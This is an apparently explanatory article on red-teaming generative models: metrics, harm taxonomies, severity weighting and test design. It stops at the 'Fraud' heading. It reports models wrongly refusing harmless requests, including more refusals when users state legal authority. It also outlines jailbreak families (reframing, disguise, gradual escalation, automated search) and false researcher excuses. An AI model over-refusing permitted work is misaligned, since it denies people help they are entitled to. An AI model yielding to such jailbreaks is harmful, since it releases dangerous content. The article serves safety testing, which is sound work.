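# Red-teaming generative models with jailbreak prompts: harm categories, judging, authorisation and AI assistance

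## What red-teaming a generative model involves

Red-teaming a generative model means trying, with permission, to make it produce output that its makers have ruled out, in order to measure and fix the failures. A generative model produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The most familiar examples are chatbots built on large language models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and add filters around them, and testers write prompts to find where these defences fail. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, reports that every major model developer claims to do some form of red-teaming. Their practices vary widely, which critics of red-teaming emphasise.

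### How a model comes to refuse, and why a refusal may not hold

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective does not rule out any continuation. Refusal mostly comes later, from further training on human judgements. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this training at the AI company Anthropic. People talked to a chatbot and tried to get it to behave badly. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those pairs to train a separate preference model, which gave more harmful replies lower scores. They then used reinforcement learning to shift the chatbot's outputs towards replies that scored higher. The preference model had to score helpfulness as well, because a chatbot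 can become harmless by refusing to help with anything.

Refusal training gives a model a learned tendency rather than an explicit rule such as "refuse requests of type X". The training rewards good behaviour on a finite set of conversations, and the model generalises from those to new requests, usually well and sometimes badly. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, traces the common families of attack to abilities that developers gave models deliberately: continuing a text in the way it began, following instructions, and applying knowledge in other languages and formats. Developers can't just remove these abilities, since they are most of what makes a model useful. So a request that a model refuses in plain English may get through if it is reworded to exploit one of these abilities and looks less like the examples in the refusal training.

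A model normally samples its reply at random from many possible ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. This is one reason Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies per turn, which gave their testers twice as many opportunities to catch a failure.

Models also wrongly refuse harmless requests, which testers call over-refusal. Lin and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and gets a refusal because of the word "kill".

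Other safeguards sit around the model. An input filter blocks prompts before they reach the model, using either keyword matching or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. An output filter checks the model's output before the user sees it. Operators can also place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and monitor accounts for abuse. Each layer has gaps. Ofcom says deliberate misspelling can defeat a content filter. A classifier can also miss phrasings unlike the ones it learned from.

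### The basic terms, and three neighbouring kinds of test

The target model is whatever the testers attack: the model with all the filters and instructions around it. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the target to produce output its safeguards were meant to prevent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, where the judge may be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. If a test set D holds |D| adversarial prompts Qᵢ, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 when the judge counts the response to Qᵢ as a success and 0 when it doesn't, then

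ASR = Σᵢ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

The attack success rate depends on how many tries are counted. A prompt that succeeds on 5% of tries has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. A paper can report either 5% or 64% as "the attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term means different things across studies and even within one, and that researchers often compare the numbers anyway.

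Red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, which makes the scores comparable. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, released a trial safety benchmark in 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teamers write prompts for one target and change them as they learn where it is weak. They find problems that a fixed list misses, but the results of two exercises are hard to compare.

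Penetration testing comes from computer security, where hired experts try to break into a system. Someone testing a jailbreak usually types into the same chat window as everyone else, without breaking into anything, and the failure is the model's reply. In security, red-teaming is also broader than penetration testing, because it covers an organisation's staff and procedures as well as its machines. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. Some with a security background object that prompting a chatbot leaves out most of what red-teaming used to mean.

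Finally, a capability test measures what a model can do. If a model gives no help with a dangerous task because it lacks the knowledge, testers learn nothing about its safeguards. Ofcom describes how ActiveFence, a company that tests models for others, has scored refusals separately from replies that show the model didn't understand the request. A safe-or-unsafe scale would count both as safe, although a more capable successor might understand the request and comply.

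### One test from start to finish

Suppose a homeware shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders, and shop policy forbids it from insulting customers. The shop agrees in writing to a test.

Before sending any prompts, the testers must agree with the shop on what counts as an insult, including whether sarcasm counts and whether a joke at the customer's expense counts if the customer asked for one. Otherwise two people will read the same reply and disagree about whether it failed. Suppose they decide that any belittling remark about the customer counts, requested or not.

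Next they write test cases. Each one consists of a prompt or conversation, the behaviour it is meant to elicit, and the rule for judging the response. Ofcom's paper describes three common scenarios, which also apply here: ordinary use (a polite customer whose lamp is late), deliberate misuse (a prankster who wants a rude reply to post online), and attempts to get around a filter. The testers also write benign controls, which are harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For example, a customer might ask what the mildly rude slogan on one of the shop's mugs says. The chatbot also fails if it refuses to describe the shop's own stock.

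The testers then try each of the 40 adversarial cases 25 times, making 1,000 attempts in all, and record the model version, system prompt and settings so that others can repeat the work. The judge finds insults in 30 replies, an attack success rate of 3%. But 26 of the 30 come from just two cases, both long quarrels about refunds. Those two cases account for 50 attempts, so their success rate is 52%. Reporting only the 3% would be accurate but would mislead the shop about its problem. A useful report gives both figures, with example replies, and lists what the testers did not cover (here, every language except English).

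The shop now has to fix the problem. It could change the system prompt, add an output filter, end conversations that turn hostile, or ask the model's supplier to retrain it. According to Ofcom's interviewees, firms find this step difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to launch. After the fix, the testers rerun the old cases and try new wordings of the two that failed, since a filter may have blocked only the particular insults in the report. They also rerun the benign controls to check that the fix hasn't made the chatbot refuse to discuss refunds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls the exercise "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

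### Where the practice came from

Appointing someone to argue the other side is an old practice, as with the Catholic Church's devil's advocates. Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term's formal use to the US military of the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s, and Microsoft set up one for AI in 2018.

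Two papers from 2022 shaped how testers now work on language models. The first, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), used one model to attack another. A "red" model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. In this test, the target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The red model wrote half a million questions without human examples. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive, but 3.7% drew an offensive reply, 18,444 in all. Some of these replies insulted the user, so the homeware shop's worry is realistic.

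When the researchers trained the red model to provoke offensive replies, the rate of such replies rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", repeatedly exploiting one reliable weakness. The higher rate reflects how hard those questions were more than how many different faults the chatbot had. Testers who automate their attacks still face this trade-off between success rate and variety.

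Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four levels of protection. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other kinds showed no such trend. Models that generated sixteen replies and offered only the least harmful were the hardest to attack at any size, though they tended to resist attacks by being evasive. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers decide. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so the dataset largely reflects what that small group thought to try.

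### The "security theater" objection

A US presidential executive order of October 2023 defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues think this definition is too loose for how much policymakers rely on it. They examined six well-known exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, what it should test, who should do it, or what should happen afterwards. Some early work called red-teaming looked more like open-ended exploration of what a model could do. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision against release. Only half led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often hard to tell whether anybody had fixed the problems. They argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every safety worry verges on "security theater", meaning measures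 that reassure people without protecting them.

Later evidence mostly supports the claim that red-teaming varies in practice. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, staff at outsourcing firms described it as adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while a risk manager described it as advance testing to keep harmful content from appearing. Another participant's team worked from a predetermined list of keywords. Ofcom reports that companies have periodically delayed or restricted a model after such tests, and gives the example of OpenAI, which limited the release of a voice-cloning system. This weakens the claim that red-teaming never leads to action.

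Saying "we red-teamed it" doesn't certify that a model is safe, because the phrase doesn't identify the target, the attacks or the standard of failure. This objection is much weaker against a particular test when the testers state all three. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they need to specify a precise criterion of success, a defined population of harmful requests from which the test prompts come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. An attack success rate is then an estimate of a definite quantity, and other people can dispute it on its merits.

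A single confirmed insult proves that the shop's chatbot can insult a customer, however haphazardly the testers found it. A test that finds no failures supports a weaker conclusion. Perez and colleagues treat such a result as evidence of low risk on the kinds of case tested, and statistics can put a bound on that risk. If testers draw 1,000 prompts independently from a defined pool, and a judge that misses nothing finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that pool is below about 0.3%. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that weren't in the pool.

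Feffer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue. In all six of their cases, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. To improve it, they propose a bank of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model they are attacking, which weakness they are looking for, what resources they have, and who is responsible for the fix.

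## How a harm policy becomes categories that can be tested

Testers who want to state which weakness they are looking for usually start from a written policy. A policy states prohibitions in general terms, such as a ban on inciting violence, but a tester needs a list of specific behaviours that two people would both recognise as failures in a model's reply. Turning the policy into this list takes a series of choices, which organisations make differently.

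### From a clause to a behaviour

One clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using fake personas to mislead people about how widely a view is held, and its examples include fake reviews. To test this clause, a tester might make deception the category and fake consumer reviews a subcategory, alongside others such as sham news sites. The subcategory contains specific behaviours, which might include writing five-star reviews of a lamp from invented customers for a seller who says he will post them. The tester pairs this behaviour with a benign control, such as a request to correct the spelling in a real customer's review.

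Each step narrows the clause. Anthropic also forbids building software to run fake accounts, and a test made up only of requests for reviews does not cover that part.

Lin and colleagues' survey describes other starting points. One team extracted 11 categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Other teams sort harms by type, by who might suffer them, by professional field, or by the situation in which someone uses the model. One of the most detailed lists divides 5 broad areas into 12 types and then into 61 specific harms. Long lists are easier to turn into tests because each entry is already close to a behaviour, but the entries often overlap. For example, a reply that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crime.

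A tester could also use a fixed set of forbidden requests instead of categories. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, object that no fixed set can capture every real risk, and that a developer who trains a model on those requests may raise its refusal rate through memorisation alone. They prefer to count any reply that meets a category's written description, whatever the request was. Their method catches more, but the result depends heavily on the description's wording.

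### Where three lists disagree

Llama Guard is a family of classifiers from Meta that label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe and name the categories it violates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default categories. Thirteen come from an earlier MLCommons list, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for one version of the classifier, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Meta added the fourteenth, which covers attempts to abuse the tools some models use to run code.

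MLCommons has since released a full benchmark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its 12 categories, which fall into three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive).
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
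- Contextual hazards, which are harmful in some products and harmless in others: sexual content and specialised advice.

Since Llama Guard and AILuminate share an ancestor, their agreement is weak evidence that either has the right categories.

Anthropic's policy, by contrast, governs what customers do with a product, so it covers conduct that may not be visible in any single reply, such as running a network of supposedly independent websites from one source.

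The lists differ most on misinformation. AILuminate has no general category for it, and Llama Guard covers it only for elections, although both include defamation. Anthropic forbids misleading information about people, groups, events, laws, health and science. A fabricated news story about a vaccine therefore breaks Anthropic's rules but probably falls outside the other two lists.

AILuminate and Llama Guard can give opposite verdicts on replies about elections. Suppose a model tells a voter when the polls close. Under Meta's rule for Llama Guard, the reply fails if the time is wrong. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to judge accuracy in this category, and the reply fails if it lacks a disclaimer. The right time without a disclaimer therefore passes under Llama Guard and fails under AILuminate, and the verdicts are reversed for the wrong time with a disclaimer. The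 AILuminate rule is easier to apply because annotators don't need to know electoral law, but it measures how cautious a reply is rather than whether it is true.

All three rule out adult erotica by default, though not equally firmly. Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts and on erotic chat applies to every user. Meta rules out depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts. Ghosh and colleagues rule out pornography and erotic chat, but they accept clinical descriptions of sex and let an operator switch the category off, for example in an adult fiction service. A tester who applies the wrong list to that service will record many failures where the product works as its owner intended.

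The policies also differ on medical, legal and financial advice. Meta's default list prohibits such advice altogether, while Ghosh and colleagues accept it with a disclaimer. Anthropic allows personal advice if a qualified person reviews it first and the recipient knows that AI produced it. The model's reply doesn't show whether that review took place, so prompts alone can't test the rule. Hacking is similarly hard to test. Anthropic permits security work that the system's owner has authorised, so the same reply can be acceptable in one conversation and a violation in another.

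Policies also change, which can make test cases out of date. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting but kept the ban on deceptive targeting, as Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports. A test case that counts every message tailored to a group of voters as a failure therefore no longer matches the policy.

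Even the same category code can stand for different harms in different lists. S4 stands for child exploitation in Llama Guard, but for guns and illegal weapons in another classifier, documented in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. A figure for "S4 failures" therefore can't be interpreted without the name and version of the list.

### What makes an output harmful

Outputs do harm in different ways, and the tester has to look for different evidence in each case.

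For weapons and hacking, the danger is information that somebody could use, not a sinister topic or tone. Ghosh and colleagues accept general knowledge that a search engine would return, but not obscure details or public facts that the model has assembled into a plan of action. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then supplied a recipe for a sauce, and they count the attack as a failure.

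The policy forbids hateful and sexual text or images in themselves, whether or not anyone acts on them. Context still matters. For instance, Ghosh and colleagues accept an account of historically hateful views in a lesson. They also define hate quite narrowly. A reply may not demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, but it may demean them for their profession, politics or criminal record.

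Whether a reply about self-harm is harmful often depends on who reads it. An explanation of how the body responds to fasting may help a nursing student but endanger someone with an eating disorder. The test case therefore has to establish who is asking, and judging the reply may require clinical knowledge. MLCommons brought in a Stanford psychiatry group to annotate replies because ordinary annotators may miss some unacceptable ones. The group developed a method for grading how much suicidal thinking a prompt shows and then using that grade to judge the reply.

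For fraud, the harm comes later, when somebody uses the text. An impostor can commit part of the crime with the same message a shop routinely sends to ask a customer to confirm a delivery address. The evidence therefore has to come from the rest of the conversation, where the user may have revealed the purpose.

The table applies this reasoning to the main classes of harm. Its boundaries mostly follow AILuminate and Anthropic's policy, but a real test would use the operator's own instead.

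| Class | Harm | Evidence of failure | Lawful neighbour that must stay allowed | Expertise needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Someone gains the means to kill many people | Specific help beyond common knowledge | History, arms control, general science | Weapons specialists, chemists, biologists |
| Hacking | Someone breaks into a system without permission | Usable code or steps, with no sign of the owner's consent | Defence, teaching, authorised testing | Security engineers |
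| Hate | The text degrades people for who they are | A reply that demeans people for a protected characteristic | History, news reporting, criticism of hate | Native speakers who know local slurs |
| Adult sexual content | Explicit material appears where it doesn't belong | Explicit text or images that this product's policy excludes | Sex education, clinical description | Policy staff, health educators |
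| Sexual exploitation of children | Abuse of children and material that sexualises them | Failure on a lawful proxy test; testers never seek the material itself | Prevention advice, help for survivors | Child-protection specialists, lawyers |
| Intimate images of real people | Sexual exposure without consent | Failure on a lawful proxy test | Ordinary portraits, advice on getting images removed | Lawyers, victim-support workers |
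| Self-harm and eating disorders | A vulnerable reader gets hurt | Methods, encouragement or tips on hiding it | Crisis support, medical information | Clinicians |
| Fraud and deceptive campaigns | Victims lose money or trust a false source | Material that serves a deception evident from the conversation | Fraud-awareness training, honest marketing | Fraud investigators |
| Misinformation | People act on false beliefs | A false claim, plausible and presented as true | Satire, labelled fiction, debunking | Fact-checkers with local knowledge |
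| Privacy | Exposure to stalking or theft | A real person's non-public address, password or account number | Public information, advice on protecting data | Privacy and security specialists |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Someone follows bad advice | Depends on the policy: a missing disclaimer, or an error | General information | Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers |

No single person can judge every row. While labelling replies, Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history because it sounds plausible.

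### Severity, and what an average hides

Failures within one category can differ greatly in severity. Revealing a stranger's home address may be a nuisance in one conversation but could get somebody killed in another where the user has just threatened that stranger. Testers can record the difference by giving each failure a severity level. A simple scale might run from minor (embarrassing and easy to undo) through serious (lasting harm to a few people) to grave (deaths, or irreversible harm on a large scale).

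Severity can also change what counts as a failure. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. The weapons rule makes sense as a test of the safeguard, which has failed even if the model lacks the knowledge to help. It is less suited to measuring danger if the danger lies in usable information, because it also counts flawed steps.

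AILuminate judges only whether a reply violates the standard, not how severely. Ghosh and colleagues list graded judgement as a possible improvement. They also distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The benchmark's violation rate doesn't measure risk in that sense, because every category gets 1,000 prompts regardless of how often real users ask about it or how bad a failure would be.

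AILuminate's overall score is the percentage of replies that violate the standard, and the top grade, Excellent, requires a score of 0.1% or less. With 12,000 prompts, that allows 12 failures. A model that leaves the disclaimer out of 12 replies about savings accounts would therefore get the same overall score as one that gives usable help with a biological weapon 12 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
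| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on specialised advice (1,000 prompts) | 12 | 0 |
| Failures on indiscriminate weapons (1,000 prompts) | 0 | 12 |
| Failures on the other ten categories (10,000 prompts) | 0 | 0 |
| Overall violation rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Severity-weighted score (minor = 1, grave = 1,000) | 0.001 | 1 |

Both models earn an Excellent overall, but a buyer would not consider them equally safe. AILuminate also grades each category separately, which helps a good deal because those grades would show where each model fails. But each model would show the same 1.2% in its weak category, and readers would have to work out for themselves that one model's failures are far worse. The category grades have another flaw, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. AILuminate files each failure under the prompt's category, so if a prompt about defamation draws out help with a crime, the failure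 counts as defamation.

The last row of the table uses severity weights. If nₖ is the number of failures at severity level k, wₖ is the weight for that level and N is the number of prompts, then

weighted score = Σₖ wₖnₖ / N

Model A scores 12 × 1 / 12,000 = 0.001 and Model B scores 12 × 1,000 / 12,000 = 1. Model B's score is now 1,000 times Model A's, but only because somebody chose 1,000 as the weight. Any finite weight also lets enough minor fixes offset a grave failure. At this weight, a developer could fix 1,000 missing disclaimers, introduce one new grave failure, and keep the same score.

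It is safer to report grave failures separately and set a limit for them that good results elsewhere can't offset. The research organisation FAR.AI took roughly this approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, and the cost in Grok's weakest domain was $24. An average across the three domains would have hidden the $24 figure.

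Each grave behaviour also needs enough prompts of its own. Suppose a model fails on none of 1,000 weapons prompts, but only 40 of them concern biological weapons. The testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate for weapons prompts overall is below 0.3%, but only that the rate for biological weapons is below about 7%.

### What a borrowed list leaves untested

Few researchers write their own list of harms. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and archives and found that 53 reuse an existing taxonomy, 4 propose one and 19 use none. The review excludes industry reports and most preprints, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The papers borrow from more than twenty datasets and benchmarks, and from moderation classifiers, four companies' usage policies and the US executive order of 2023. Some of these sources make odd taxonomies, such as a collection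 of toxic comments from Wikipedia and a simulated shopping website.

Borrowing a list of categories saves work and makes results easier to compare, but the test will miss any harm the list leaves out. The homeware shop from the earlier example wanted a chatbot that never insults customers. Under AILuminate, insulting a customer's taste in lamps isn't hate, because taste isn't a sensitive personal characteristic, and no other category covers it. Llama Guard's default list has the same gap. If the shop borrowed either list, a chatbot that insulted every customer's taste could pass with no recorded failures.

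Larger harms can be left out in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues list bias, environmental impact and inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that AILuminate does not cover. OpenAI's moderation tool has no misinformation category, and when Wan and colleagues tested it, 23 of the 35 harmful replies it missed were answers to requests for misinformation.

A borrowed list also reflects the assumptions of the place where it was written. AILuminate's team was international, but it wrote the standard in American English and in line with US norms. MLCommons now also offers the benchmark in French and Chinese, with the same 12 categories. A translated prompt may not reflect how speakers of that language abuse one another. For Hindi, MLCommons commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech to write 1,000 new prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers,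 psychologists and journalists. The original suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture.

Testers can still start from a borrowed list of categories. They can put each clause of the operator's policy in one column and the matching category in the next. They need to write new behaviours for any clause without a match, and may need to drop any category without a matching clause. Meta lets users rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, so testers can give the classifier the edited list, but they should check that it applies the new wording correctly.

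Testers can then report results cell by cell. Hu and colleagues propose a measure called coverage, which is the share of category-language pairs for which an automated attacker finds more than a set number of distinct successful prompts within a fixed budget. Llama Guard's 14 categories and 8 languages make 112 such pairs. High coverage can mean a weak target or a strong attacker. The measure stops one easy category from inflating the total, but it gives defamation in French the same weight as biological weapons in English, so testers still need to report grave failures separately.

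## How test prompts are designed for each class of harm

Testers need prompts for every harm category and language they want results for. Much of the design work is deciding how the prompts should differ, because those differences determine what testers can conclude when some prompts succeed and others fail.

### The parts of a test case

A test case specifies the behaviour the tester is trying to elicit, the supposed user and setting, the manner of asking, the language, the number of turns, and the rule for judging the reply. For example, a tester might try to get the homeware shop's chatbot to write a fake message from the shop's courier asking for a card number. The supposed user is a man in the order-enquiry chat who says he wants other people's card details. He asks plainly, in English, in a single turn. The chatbot fails if it writes a message he could send, and passes if it refuses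 or explains how customers can recognise such messages.

Prompt designers can easily overlook who the supposed user is. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues had suppliers write equal numbers of prompts for two personas. The naive user asks for harmful help directly, while the knowledgeable user has a basic idea of how safeguards work and offers a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither persona studies the refusals and adapts, and every conversation lasts one turn, so a good AILuminate grade is weak evidence that a model would resist a persistent attacker.

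Test designers can also use a program to assemble instructions for human testers. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that fills in a template with up to five instructions: the policy rule to break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester picks in advance, and, for hate and stereotypes, the group to target. Using these instructions, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns.

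### Why the parts need crossing

If the shop's testers write all their disguised requests in English and all their plain ones in Spanish, and the disguised requests succeed more often, they can't tell whether the disguise or the language is the cause. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help. They can separate the two effects by writing both disguised and plain requests in each language.

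Crossing attributes such as race and gender also finds failures that depend on the combination, which a test that varied each attribute separately would miss. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races, or between genders, in how often their target model produced hate or stereotypes about them. But the combination of race and gender predicted failures better than their separate effects added together, and exploratory checks pointed to some groups of non-white women.

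The number of test cases needed to cover every combination grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so ten cases for each would mean 10,240 cases. STAR instead draws combinations at random, which is enough to estimate the effect of each factor. Testers who want a reliable figure for each pair of values, such as each race with each gender, need a sample that grows with the number of pairs.

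The "manner" factor should always include a plain request with no trick in it. If a model already writes the courier message for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets the same message hasn't bypassed any safeguard. A jailbreak's effect is the increase in success rate over the plain request, which testers can calculate only if they run both versions of the same request.

The other values come from the known families of jailbreak. Lin and colleagues classify these by the model ability each one exploits, but grouping them by what the tester changes is enough for planning a test. Reframing places the request in a context where answering seems acceptable, such as fiction or professional work. Disguise alters the form of the request so that a model or filter is less likely to recognise it. Gradual escalation starts with something harmless and approaches the forbidden behaviour over several turns.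 Automated search uses a program to try many prompts and keep those that get closer to a goal. Lin and colleagues describe each such program by the prompts it can reach, the goal it scores them against and how it moves from one prompt to the next. They find that search scales well but often lacks variety, and suggest steering it with the families that people discovered by hand.

### Benign controls

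In a benign control for the courier message, a customer might paste in a text he has received and ask whether it really came from the courier. The prompt contains the same words, but the model should help.

Public sets of such prompts include XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 across ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which examines small models in criminal-law work, reports that XSTest identified oversensitivity to particular words as a main cause of false refusals. In the legal tests, stating that the user had legal authority made the models refuse more often, and a separate cybersecurity study found the same for users who said they had authorisation. Models may learn to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. Whatever the cause, the control prompts should include some in which honest users explain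 their jobs.

Testers might hope to do without controls on the assumption that a model that refuses a lot is at least safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and many of them are small and old by 2026 standards. But the individual results are enough to refute the assumption:

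| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can answer harmless requests and also respond safely to harmful ones, at least on these prompts.

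Models sample their replies, so a single refusal may be chance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to six models, then retried each refused prompt outside the harmful group four times. Retrying lets a tester distinguish a prompt that a model always refuses from one it refuses occasionally.

### What changes from one class to another

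#### Weapons

Specialists have to help write test prompts about weapons, because a layperson can't tell which information would help someone build one. A prompt that supplies a missing technical detail is itself hazardous, and it simulates an attacker who knows more than most. The prompt should therefore contain only public information, and only the few people who need the detailed marking criteria should see them.

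How precisely a prompt names the weapon also affects whether the attack succeeds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, which sent 22,500 attacks to five target models. For physical harm, the broadest instructions named only the domain, and the most specific named the manufacture of a particular toxin. Against the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the broad version succeeded 13.9% of the time and the specific one 5.3%. The researchers attribute this gap to models refusing more often when a request names a notorious danger.

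Some of the successes with broad requests may have been much milder than help with a toxin, because the judge counted any usable help with physical harm. The results therefore don't show that broad requests are more dangerous. Still, a weapons test that used only notorious names would mostly examine the part of the policy that developers guard best. A good test set includes both kinds of request, with separate results for each.

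Testers also have to decide when to stop. A test of safeguards only needs to show that they failed, so the tester can end the conversation once a reply starts to give specific help, and should not ask for the missing steps. A cap on reply length can stop the model from generating the rest of the reply. Feffer and colleagues published only enough of one reply about a toxin to show that it contained technical detail, cutting it off before the operative steps. They kept the full set of attacks and replies private, to be shared on request with researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. However, they had still generated the complete replies, which a length cap would have prevented.

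If testers stop a response early, the short fragment may not show whether the model is giving real help or has agreed to help and then produced nonsense, like the model mentioned earlier that agreed to give a bomb recipe but gave one for a sauce. A specialist can often tell from the first concrete detail. If not, the testers can record the case as "agreed, content unverified" and measure the model's capability in a separate test under tighter security.

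#### Self-harm and eating disorders

For self-harm, the typical user is vulnerable and often isn't trying to bypass the model's safeguards. Ofcom describes a fictional test of a chatbot on a social media service that children use heavily. One persona is a child who comes across eating-disorder content while chatting about food, exercise or celebrities. Another already has an eating disorder and looks for this content, sometimes using code words. An outside specialist helps define what counts as harmful and write the scenarios. The team writes the first prompts by hand, then uses a language model to produce variations, bringing the total to 10,000.

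Ofcom estimates that the work takes 12 people 143 person-days. The eating disorder specialist spends 33 of those days, only on planning, analysis and the report, while ten technologists spend a total of 50 running the prompts. That division suits a test with fixed prompts, but it leaves the specialist out of the conversations. Someone in distress reacts to what the chatbot has just said, and a clinician would notice when the next scripted message no longer makes sense.

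Self-harm tests should include long conversations in which the user keeps talking without trying to manipulate the model, with the mood worsening or improving. One of Ofcom's interviewees said firms are less likely to act on a failure that took more than 20 turns to produce, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That reasoning makes sense for a prankster who wears a chatbot down, but much less for a lonely person who talks to one every night.

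The benign controls include prompts from people who are recovering, relatives looking for advice, and students. The judging rule also needs a provision that other classes don't. A flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with nowhere to turn, so testers may want to count a refusal as a failure unless it also points to help.

#### Hate

Hateful language often varies from place to place. Ofcom describes an exercise by the testing company ActiveFence in which specialists produced more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Native speakers wrote or translated the prompts. The Bengali prompts on hate used the phrases of Bangladeshi nationalists who target Hindus.

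Local knowledge seems to matter more for judging than for attacking. Weidinger and colleagues compared members of the targeted group with non-members. Members judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and non-members in 41%. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. The two groups did not differ significantly in how successful their attacks were. A team with few native speakers or group members should probably assign them to judging first.

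A test for hate needs harmless prompts about each group as well as attacks on it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said he was proud to be Jewish. The highest rate of harmful replies for any group and model was 8.99%, for Airavata on prompts about mental disability. A single figure for hate would hide both the refusals and the harmful replies, and a test limited to race and religion would miss the harmful replies about mental disability.

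#### Fraud

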